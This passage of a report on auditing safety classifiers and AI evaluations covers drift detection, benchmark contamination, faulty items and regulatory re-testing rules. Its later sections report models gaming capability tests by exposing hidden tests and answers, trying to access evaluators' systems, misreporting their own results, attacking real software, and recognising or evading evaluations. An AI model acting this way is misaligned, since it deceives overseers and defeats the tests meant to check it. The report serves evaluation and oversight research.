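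Weighted sampling makes better use of the same 2,000 labels by selecting suspicious requests more often. Each labelled request then gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. In this example, the operator also runs a second classifier.

| Group | Requests | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by main classifier | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
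| Flagged only by second classifier | 8,000 | 800 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Passed by both | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated false negative rate is 80 / (800 + 80), or 9.1%. The audit found 88 harmful requests, including eight misses, which is enough to study what went wrong.

The last row is the least certain. Finding no harmful requests among 1,000 labels means only that the true share is probably below 0.3%, or 2,970 of the group's 990,000 requests. With 2,970 misses, the false negative rate would be 79%. A single harmful request among the 1,000 would have raised the estimate from 9% to 57%. To bring the upper limit for this group down to 80 misses, the operator would need about 37,000 labels with no harm found. An audit report should give the upper limit as well as the estimate. The simple 3/*n* rule does not apply to the combined result because the labels have different weights.

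The main classifier's own score is a poor basis for choosing which passed requests to check. Sandoval and Topcu found that the classifier often gives confidently safe scores to the harmful items it misses. In all 12 of their comparisons, a probe on the classifier's internal activations caught more of the missed items than the score alone.

A language model can label far more requests than people can, but it also makes errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many machine labels with a few human ones. In its tests on question-answering models, this considerably shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models shortened it further. People should still check a random sample of the requests that the labelling model labels harmless, since it may miss the same harmful requests as the classifier.

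Labels also have to arrive in time. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier and a monitor that checks its precision. With instant labels, the monitor raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. Delaying the labels by a week postponed the alarm by several steps of 1.7 days each. When labels took months or years, as they realistically would, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

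### Adding up small deviations

Weekly results vary by chance, so an operator who reacts to every bad week will raise many false alarms, while one who waits for a terrible week may overlook a steady decline. A sequential test combines the weeks. In the version called CUSUM (cumulative sum), the operator updates a running total every week:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's misses − allowance).

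The allowance lies between the normal number of misses and the number that would be unacceptable. Weeks with fewer misses than the allowance bring the total back towards zero, and the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit.

Suppose an operator tests 200 fresh harmful cases a week. The classifier normally misses about 4 (2%), and 8 (4%) would be unacceptable, so the allowance is the midpoint, 6. In this run, the true miss rate doubles to 4% at the start of week 7.

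| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

With a limit of 2, the operator gets a false alarm in week 3 and a correct one in week 8. Raising the limit to 5 removes the false alarm but delays the correct one to week 9. A rule that triggers an alarm only after ten or more misses in a single week would still not have triggered one by then. The next table shows how these rules perform on average, assuming weekly misses follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

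| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 2 | 18 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| Running total reaches 5 | 173 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| Ten misses in one week | 123 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

Raising the limit from 2 to 5 delays detection by little more than a week and makes false alarms almost ten times rarer. If a week of extra misses could be catastrophic, the lower limit may still be worth two or three false alarms a year. CUSUM has a modest advantage over the single-week rule for a sudden doubling, but it is better suited to smaller, lasting increases.

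The same method works without labels if the operator tracks a quantity such as the rate of disagreement. Tan (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, applies this kind of statistical process control to unlabelled data, though only in simulations. An alarm then shows only that the quantity has changed, so the operator still has to check whether the classifier has got worse.

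### What automatic drift detectors have achieved

Published detection rates depend on how the researchers count alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set period after the drift begins, as repeated if it follows a correct one in that period, and as false otherwise. A longer period makes the same detector look better, so a buyer should ask how long the period was.

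Few malware studies measure whether an alarm comes before accuracy falls. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tested three detectors that need no labels, and retrained classifiers only when a detector signalled drift. The best-performing type of classifier reached 93.8–94.9% accuracy this way, compared with 96.7% with retraining on every batch of 50 files and 82.5% with no retraining. Using the detectors took 58–69% less retraining than retraining on every batch. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the classifiers on test data and chose detector settings after seeing the results. They also didn't compare the detectors with retraining on every third batch, which would have reduced retraining by about as much. The classifiers distinguished malware families from each other, and drift is easier to detect in that task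 than in telling malware from harmless files.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) looked for advance warning of changes in accuracy. They trained a new decision tree on each two-month period of Windows malware, measured how much its rules differed from the previous tree's, and compared that difference with the change in accuracy in the following period.

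For classifiers that separated two malware families, the best signal had an average correlation of 0.42 with the later change, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. The correlation for Transcendent's rejection rate was 0.23. For classifiers that separated malware from harmless files, which is what most operators need, the rule-based signals were unreliable. One had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. With two-week periods, the best average correlation was only 0.11. The study therefore offers some evidence of a two-month lead, but only for the narrow task of separating two malware families. The method also needs labels for each period to train the new tree, so late labels would shorten or eliminate the lead.

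In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of Windows files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The table shows how the detector later performed without retraining.

| Month | False positive rate | Malware caught | Share of malware from new families | New families caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 70% |
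| January 2020 | 0.35% | 98.5% | 1.8% | 78% |
| February 2020 | 0.62% | 98.6% | 2.3% | 75% |
| May 2020 | 0.05% | 97.6% | 11.9% | 96% |
| July 2020 | 0.06% | 96.2% | 18.1% | 94% |
| September 2020 | 0.10% | 96.2% | 11.7% | 89% |

AUC never fell below 0.9986. Canale concludes that drift appears in the false alarm rate and in new families long before it appears in AUC, and recommends monitoring how often the threshold produces alerts. This is sensible for catching a surge of false alarms, but the figures don't show that a surge predicts missed malware. False alarms peaked five months before the catch rate reached its low, but were back to normal by May. Retraining every month hardly reduced January's false alarms, which suggests unusual harmless files caused them.

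New families explain less than half of the later decline. In July, the detector missed 3.8% of malware, with new families accounting for about 1.1 percentage points and known families for the rest. An operator who labelled only unfamiliar files would have overlooked the misses from known families.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) proposes a signal that could reveal such changes. It measures how many of the features associated with malware or harmless files in the training data keep that association in the next month or quarter. This shows directly whether the patterns a detector relies on still hold, but it also requires new labels.

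The best recent monitor for safety classifiers detects harm in progress. Sandoval and Topcu used their probe to estimate how often Llama Guard 3 was wrong, and applied a sequential test to the estimates. The monitor detected all 100 simulated campaigns, typically when the campaign made up 11.5% of traffic, compared with 13.4% for the KS monitor. At the rate they increased the attacks, about 420 campaign items had arrived by the typical alarm, compared with about 570 for the KS monitor. However, the probe-based monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams, while the KS monitor raised none.

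When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row and added each one to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic, two of the later campaigns raised no alarm. Updating the baseline after every incident can therefore make a monitor less sensitive to the next one.

### Early warnings and confirmations

New harmful cases from outside the operator's own traffic can give the earliest warning of decay. An operator can run a new image generator's output through a detector on the day of release, before many people have switched to it. It can also test a classifier against a jailbreak as soon as one appears on a forum or in a paid attacker's report. These tests cover only threats that somebody has found, but they can give warning before users are harmed.

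Shifts in inputs and scores, and growing disagreement between detectors, usually appear only after the traffic has started to change, but they can still appear weeks before an operator has enough labels to measure the loss of accuracy. The 2026 studies don't show that these signals reliably precede the fall in accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to start labelling but is not enough to justify withdrawing a classifier.

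Operators can use a fixed test set to confirm a software fault almost at once, and labelled traffic to confirm that harm is getting through. Sandoval and Topcu needed a median of 600 labels to resolve each alarm, which would take about eight days at 80 reviews a day. Operators should reserve that capacity and also label some traffic when no monitor is raising an alarm. The Windows malware detector lost accuracy mostly on familiar malware families, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar items could easily miss that.

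## Signs that an evaluation no longer measures what it claims

People can check a deployed classifier by labelling a sample of its traffic and counting the mistakes. An evaluation is harder to check because nobody has an answer key for "software engineering ability" or "willingness to break rules". Its owner has to argue that the tasks represent something broader. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability or tendency it claims to measure, and it can lose that validity even if its tasks and grading rules stay the same.

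Saturation is easy to see because the scores bunch together, but a test can lose construct validity without its scores showing it. Suppose a coding test has 200 tasks, and the solutions to 60 of them have leaked onto the web. Two models can each solve half of the tasks they have never seen. Model A learned the leaked solutions in training, so it solves those 60 tasks and half of the other 140, and scores 65%. Model B did not, and scores 50%. The test separates the two models clearly and leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but the 15-point gap comes entirely from Model A's exposure to the leaked solutions.

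A widely used test can appear sound even when many of its tasks are broken. SWE-bench Pro is a collection of programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a range that would normally suggest a sound test. OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken.

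### Wide or one-sided intervals

METR calculates the uncertainty interval for a time horizon by randomly resampling its tasks and attempts many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The interval often extends about a factor of two in each direction, according to a March 2026 METR note. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which reached 2.3-fold below the estimate but 5.5-fold above it. No task in the collection was longer than 30 hours, so everything above that point came from extending a curve past the data.

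An evaluator should review a test when the upper end of the best model's confidence interval exceeds the difficulty of the hardest item. As a second check, the evaluator can recalculate the score, leaving out each of the hardest items in turn. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to 8 or 20 hours, from what he remembered as about 14½. The technology news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

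A wide interval can also just mean that the test is small. In that case, the interval tends to be wide in both directions, and adding tasks of the same difficulty will narrow it. An interval that is wide in one direction narrows only when someone adds tasks the model fails.

### Results that depend on the analysis

METR's full formula for the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

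chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each model. If a model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, its horizon is 12 hours with a *β* of 1 but only 8.7 hours with a *β* of 1.3.

This makes the horizon depend on results that ought to be irrelevant. AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, including those it had failed, the estimated horizon fell by a quarter. The table gives this result and the results of some other defensible analyses of the same model.

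| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

To adjust for errors in the recorded task lengths, METR first estimated how large those errors were. About 80% of individual human times seem to fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR then deliberately added more error, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It warns that the result is very uncertain.

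All five figures lie within the published interval, though the last one only barely. They also all move in the same direction, so the standard method probably overestimates the strongest models. That is tolerable in a rule-out evaluation, where overestimating is the safer error, but it is a bad fault in a forecast of AI progress.

An evaluation should be reviewed if reasonable methods give the newest model scores that differ by more than about 1.5-fold, or by any amount that reverses a decision. Fitting a different curve was enough to change Opus 4.6's time horizon by that much, though most other models moved less. A large change may just reflect an ordinary mistake. METR found that a setting in its own software had made all the curves slightly too flat, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A correction that moves old and new models by the same factor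 only changes the unit of measurement, but this one moved the strongest models most, which suggests that too few hard tasks were constraining their estimates.

### Cheating

A model cheats on a capability test when it improves its result by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden method. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

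The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways of handling a cheating attempt is right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

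METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Evaluators should score the test twice, counting cheating first as failure and then as success, and review the test if the two scores lead to different decisions. They can do this without settling what the model intended, but they need to find the cheating, usually by running a second AI system over the records as a monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) refined its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

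Sometimes the test is at fault. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and some "cheating" is a shortcut that nobody ruled out. In an extreme case at AISI, a configuration error made a cybersecurity task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. That behaviour is alarming, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved a working version of the task. Before blaming the model, an evaluator should confirm that a person can complete the task within the stated rules.

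A falling cheating rate may also mean that a test no longer detects cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether models are cheating less or hiding it better requires the paired tests described below under evaluation awareness.

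### Test material in the training data

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task describes a bug that has since been fixed, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

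One reason was that models had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for 15 turns, trying different approaches to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

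These examples show that exposure happened but not how much it raised the scores, which impossible tasks indicate better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, generally because the hidden tests required something the description didn't mention. One required a setting with a particular name, and the model recalled in its reasoning both the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task test, while the best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so exposure need not explain the whole rise, but its effect could easily be as large as the differences that people were treating as progress.

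Another way to measure exposure is to compare scores on public and private tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5–10%, in either direction, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR concluded that training on the public tasks probably didn't cause this drop, despite its size. Nearly all of it came from a few public research tasks about optimizing code or models. Opus 4.6 does unusually well on such tasks in general, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization.

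The public tasks differed in kind from the private ones, so the comparison mixed the effects of exposure and skill. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new private tasks that match the public ones in type and difficulty. A larger score gap between the matched tasks than chance would explain should prompt review. Evaluators should remove an item immediately if a model can recite an answer that nobody could work out from the question.

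### Faulty items among the remaining failures

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of the tasks were unfair. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details such as a particular function name. In 26, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

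The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Those faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, so a model that solved every other task but couldn't solve these without inside knowledge would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, less than three points lower.

Most tests contain some faulty questions. These matter little while models still fail many sound questions, but they make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors. The last column below assumes that a model gets all of those questions wrong.

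| Model | MMLU score | Failures | Largest share of failures due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 56.1% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 13.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% | 9.8% | 66% |

A reasonable time to audit the remaining failures is when faulty items could account for half of them, which happens when the failure rate falls to twice the share of faulty items. That point is a score of 87% for MMLU and would have been 67% for SWE-bench Verified, well below the scores at which OpenAI audited it. The share of faulty items is unknown beforehand, but auditing a random sample of 100 items when the test is new gives a rough estimate.

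An item that every model fails may be faulty or simply hard, and hard items are the valuable ones in a rule-out evaluation. To tell the difference, reviewers should ask whether a competent person could pass with only the task description. They should also check some items that models pass, because fixing faults only in the failed items raises every model's score and leaves overly lenient items in place.

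An evaluation can stop measuring what it claims even if experts reviewed it at the start. Three experts checked each SWE-bench Verified task in 2024, but OpenAI later recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a later audit.

### Graders that no longer agree with people

Developers usually validate an automated grader on output from the models available at the time. Newer models may solve a task in a way its author never considered, find a partial solution that happens to pass, or describe poor work more convincingly. Any of these can change the error rate of an unmodified grader.

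In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI and human reviewers disagreed about how many tasks in a current benchmark were broken. An AI filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on hidden tests that are too lenient, which inflate scores by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the AI reviewers were weakest at noticing it.

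Even the engineers' figure may be too low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. By that figure, about 25% of the tasks had other main faults, most of which make it hard for correct work to pass. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite such a fault, either by a lucky guess or because it had seen the project before.

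This audit examined the test items and the code that grades them. It did not compare a language model's marks for essays or research plans with human marks, so its rates say little about that kind of grader. An evaluator who uses one has to measure its errors on each new generation of models. Suppose a grader passes 70% of a new model's answers. People re-mark 200 of the passes and reject 12%, then re-mark 200 of the failures and accept 5%. The corrected score is

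0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 63%.

If people had rejected only 5% of the passes when the grader was new, the rise to 12% would be too large to attribute to chance with samples of this size, but not with samples of 100 answers each. A statistically clear rise should prompt a review, as should a correction that moves the score across a decision threshold.

When people disagree with a grader, the grader may still be right. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that invite cheating. The author at first assumed the grader's few accusations were bugs, because the model's account of its work seemed sound. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code and that the grader was right. People who re-mark answers should therefore check the work itself before reading the model's description of it.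 Two people should mark some of the same answers, since a grader can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

### Evaluation awareness

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the institute's tests of leading models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

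When a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, evaluators lose a useful check, which is to compare those runs with the ones where it did not. In 500 runs, only about 20 would be free of suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 14%, and those runs may be unusual in other ways. The figure does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested, that it behaved better as a result, or that 96% of the results are false. A careful agent might routinely raise the possibility of a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway.

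An evaluation's validity depends on how far awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring this. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge scored how strongly any recognition of a test was connected to the model's choices. The judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because readers cannot correct the results for awareness without knowing the direction and size of its effect.

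Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use.

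Fable 5.2 reacted differently in a small experiment by peralice, who describes the results as tentative. In one task, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The two studies may not conflict, because the added line hints at the purpose of the test as well as its existence. Together they suggest that evaluators should check what a model thinks is being measured, not just whether it suspects a test.

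The best available measure is a paired test, in which the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without a cue that the model is being tested and compares the behaviour. About 35 runs of each kind are usually enough to detect a fall in shortcut use from 34% to 7%, but detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430. Any difference too large to be chance should prompt review, because it shows that the result depends on something other than the model's normal tendencies. The difference may be innocent, if the cue only clarified the rules. The evaluator can check whether that was enough to change the behaviour by running a third version of the prompt that forbids the shortcut without mentioning a test.

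Evaluation awareness weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. When Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of AISI's tests in July 2026, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the rate of bad behaviour may be higher in a test than in real use.

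Measurements of awareness may themselves go stale, because most of them rely on what a model writes while reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to. A low rate of written suspicion about being tested will therefore become less reassuring with each generation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than the institute had expected in May.

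Awareness can also appear quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. A paired test on last year's model therefore provides no evidence about this year's model.

### Scores that part from real work

The most direct check on a capability test is to give the same models real work. In Hong's comparison at Epoch AI in November 2026, mentioned earlier, all six models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that led its index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

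In an earlier round in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked each piece of work against the requirements an employee would have to meet. The leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

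This kind of gap doesn't prove that the benchmarks are wrong, because the standard for real work is much stricter. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. At 98%, it meets them all 67% of the time. So a model can improve a lot without completing any more tasks, then suddenly start completing most of them. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and the average is lower than it would otherwise be because Epoch removed a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

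Evaluators should review a benchmark if its scores rise over two successive model releases but the share of requirements met on a fixed set of real tasks does not. They should first check that the models had the same tools and background information in both settings, since a lack of context can make a capable model look incompetent. In a rule-out evaluation, the dangerous gap is the opposite one, where a model does something in real use that it failed to do in the test. A single confirmed case voids the rule-out.

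The table lists the signs from earliest to latest. The order and the ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and a particular test may show the signs in a different order.

| Sign | When it can first appear | Evidence that it distorts results |
|---|---|---|
| Test material in training data | As soon as the tasks are public, before anyone tests a new model | Strong that it happens; moderate on how much it raises scores |
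| Evaluation awareness | In the first runs of a new model | Strong that it is common; mixed on its effect |
| Cheating | In the first runs of a new model | Strong; it changed one estimate at least 24-fold |
| Graders that disagree with people | In the first runs, but only if people re-mark the answers | Moderate for tests of code; weak for AI judges |
| Wide or one-sided intervals | When the best models start to solve the hardest tasks | Strong |
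| Results that depend on the analysis | At about the same time as one-sided intervals | Moderate; one detailed study of one test |
| Faulty items among the failures | When models have solved most of the sound items | Strong; two large audits of coding tests |
| Scores that part from real work | After release, once people have tried the model on real tasks | Moderate; a few tasks from one organisation |

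## Re-testing rules in company frameworks and law

An evaluation can become invalid while its scores still look sound, so running it again on each new model may not reveal the problem. The re-testing rules in company frameworks and laws mostly apply to the model and the safeguards around it, rather than to the evaluation itself. Of the five sets of rules compared below, only the EU's Code of Practice clearly makes a faulty evaluation a reason for a new assessment, and it sets no schedule for checking evaluations for faults.

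### What prompts a new assessment

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve developers had one when METR compiled its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It also covers SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and the safety chapter of the EU Code, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

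| Rules | Compute threshold | Regular interval | Events that prompt a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | None | Risk report every 3–6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | None | None for testing models | New frontier model; major change in how people can use a model; update with unexpectedly large gains |
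| Google, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | None in the company's summary | None in the company's summary | Signs that a model has reached a listed capability level |
| EU Code (10 July 2025) | 10²⁵ training operations | Updated report every six months on a developer's most capable models; yearly review of its framework | Material change in a model's abilities, tools or use; serious incident; evidence that undermines earlier evaluations |
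| SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | 10²⁶ training operations | Yearly review of the framework; summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |

The two compute thresholds determine which models the law covers but don't set when to test them again. A developer that doubles its training compute from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations does not cross another threshold. The EU's threshold is a presumption, so the Commission can also designate models below it. In California, the yearly review and the summaries apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

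Companies once used compute to decide when to re-test their models. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Anthropic used a factor of four and Google DeepMind a factor of six. All three have since dropped these multiples. Compute multiples don't account for improvements from better tools or longer reasoning, which can make a model more capable without much extra training.

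If someone is already testing, a trigger based on capability can prompt action months sooner than a six-monthly review. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity over a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and announced this the next day.

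### Does anyone have to re-test the evaluation?

Among the company frameworks, Anthropic's policy comes closest to a rule for re-testing evaluations. For models that could automate AI research, the company plans alignment assessments that include "adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". In such an exercise, one team might hide a flaw in a model and see whether the auditors find it. This tests the evaluation directly, but Anthropic sets no interval or minimum result for it.

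The company's rule for safeguards is more specific. Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. But it doesn't specify which attacks to use in the comparison, so a new classifier could match the original against the attacks of 2025 and still fail against those of 2026. To check the promise properly, Anthropic would have to test both classifiers on current attacks, and even a good result would show only that the new one is no worse than the old one.

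OpenAI's framework pairs automated tests with "deep dives", slower studies that can include expert red-teaming. Deep dives can reveal that an automated test has become misleading, but OpenAI does not commit to repeating them on a schedule to re-validate the tests. The framework also requires a new assessment if a change in how people can use a model makes the existing report on its capabilities or safeguards inapplicable.

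Google DeepMind promises to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". Under an earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, the company would set an alert threshold far enough below the dangerous level that a model should trigger it before the next round of tests. If progress sped up, the company could lower the threshold or test more often. These adjustments can correct the test's safety margin, but only if the test still measures the right thing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the latest version's stronger security requirements but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement.

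Only the EU Code has an explicit rule. A developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include major improvements in testing methods and developments that undermine the "external validity" of earlier evaluations, meaning how well their results apply outside the test. Discovering that a rule-out evaluation had been saturated, or that a model had recognised and gamed it, would also seem to be grounds for an update.

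This requirement depends on somebody discovering the problem first, so a developer that never audits its tests may never have grounds to update its report. The six-monthly update doesn't fill this gap, because a developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, even if attackers and testing methods have changed a great deal.

SB 53 lets developers choose their tests. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deploying a model. The law does not require a company to promise to re-validate its evaluations every six months, but if the company put that promise in its framework, the promise would become enforceable.

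It therefore matters which document contains a commitment. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and EU requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its broader practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin calls it weaker than the company's own policy and says it contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Anyone judging a laboratory should check whether a re-testing promise appears in the compliance framework or only in the voluntary policy.

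### From thresholds to risk reports

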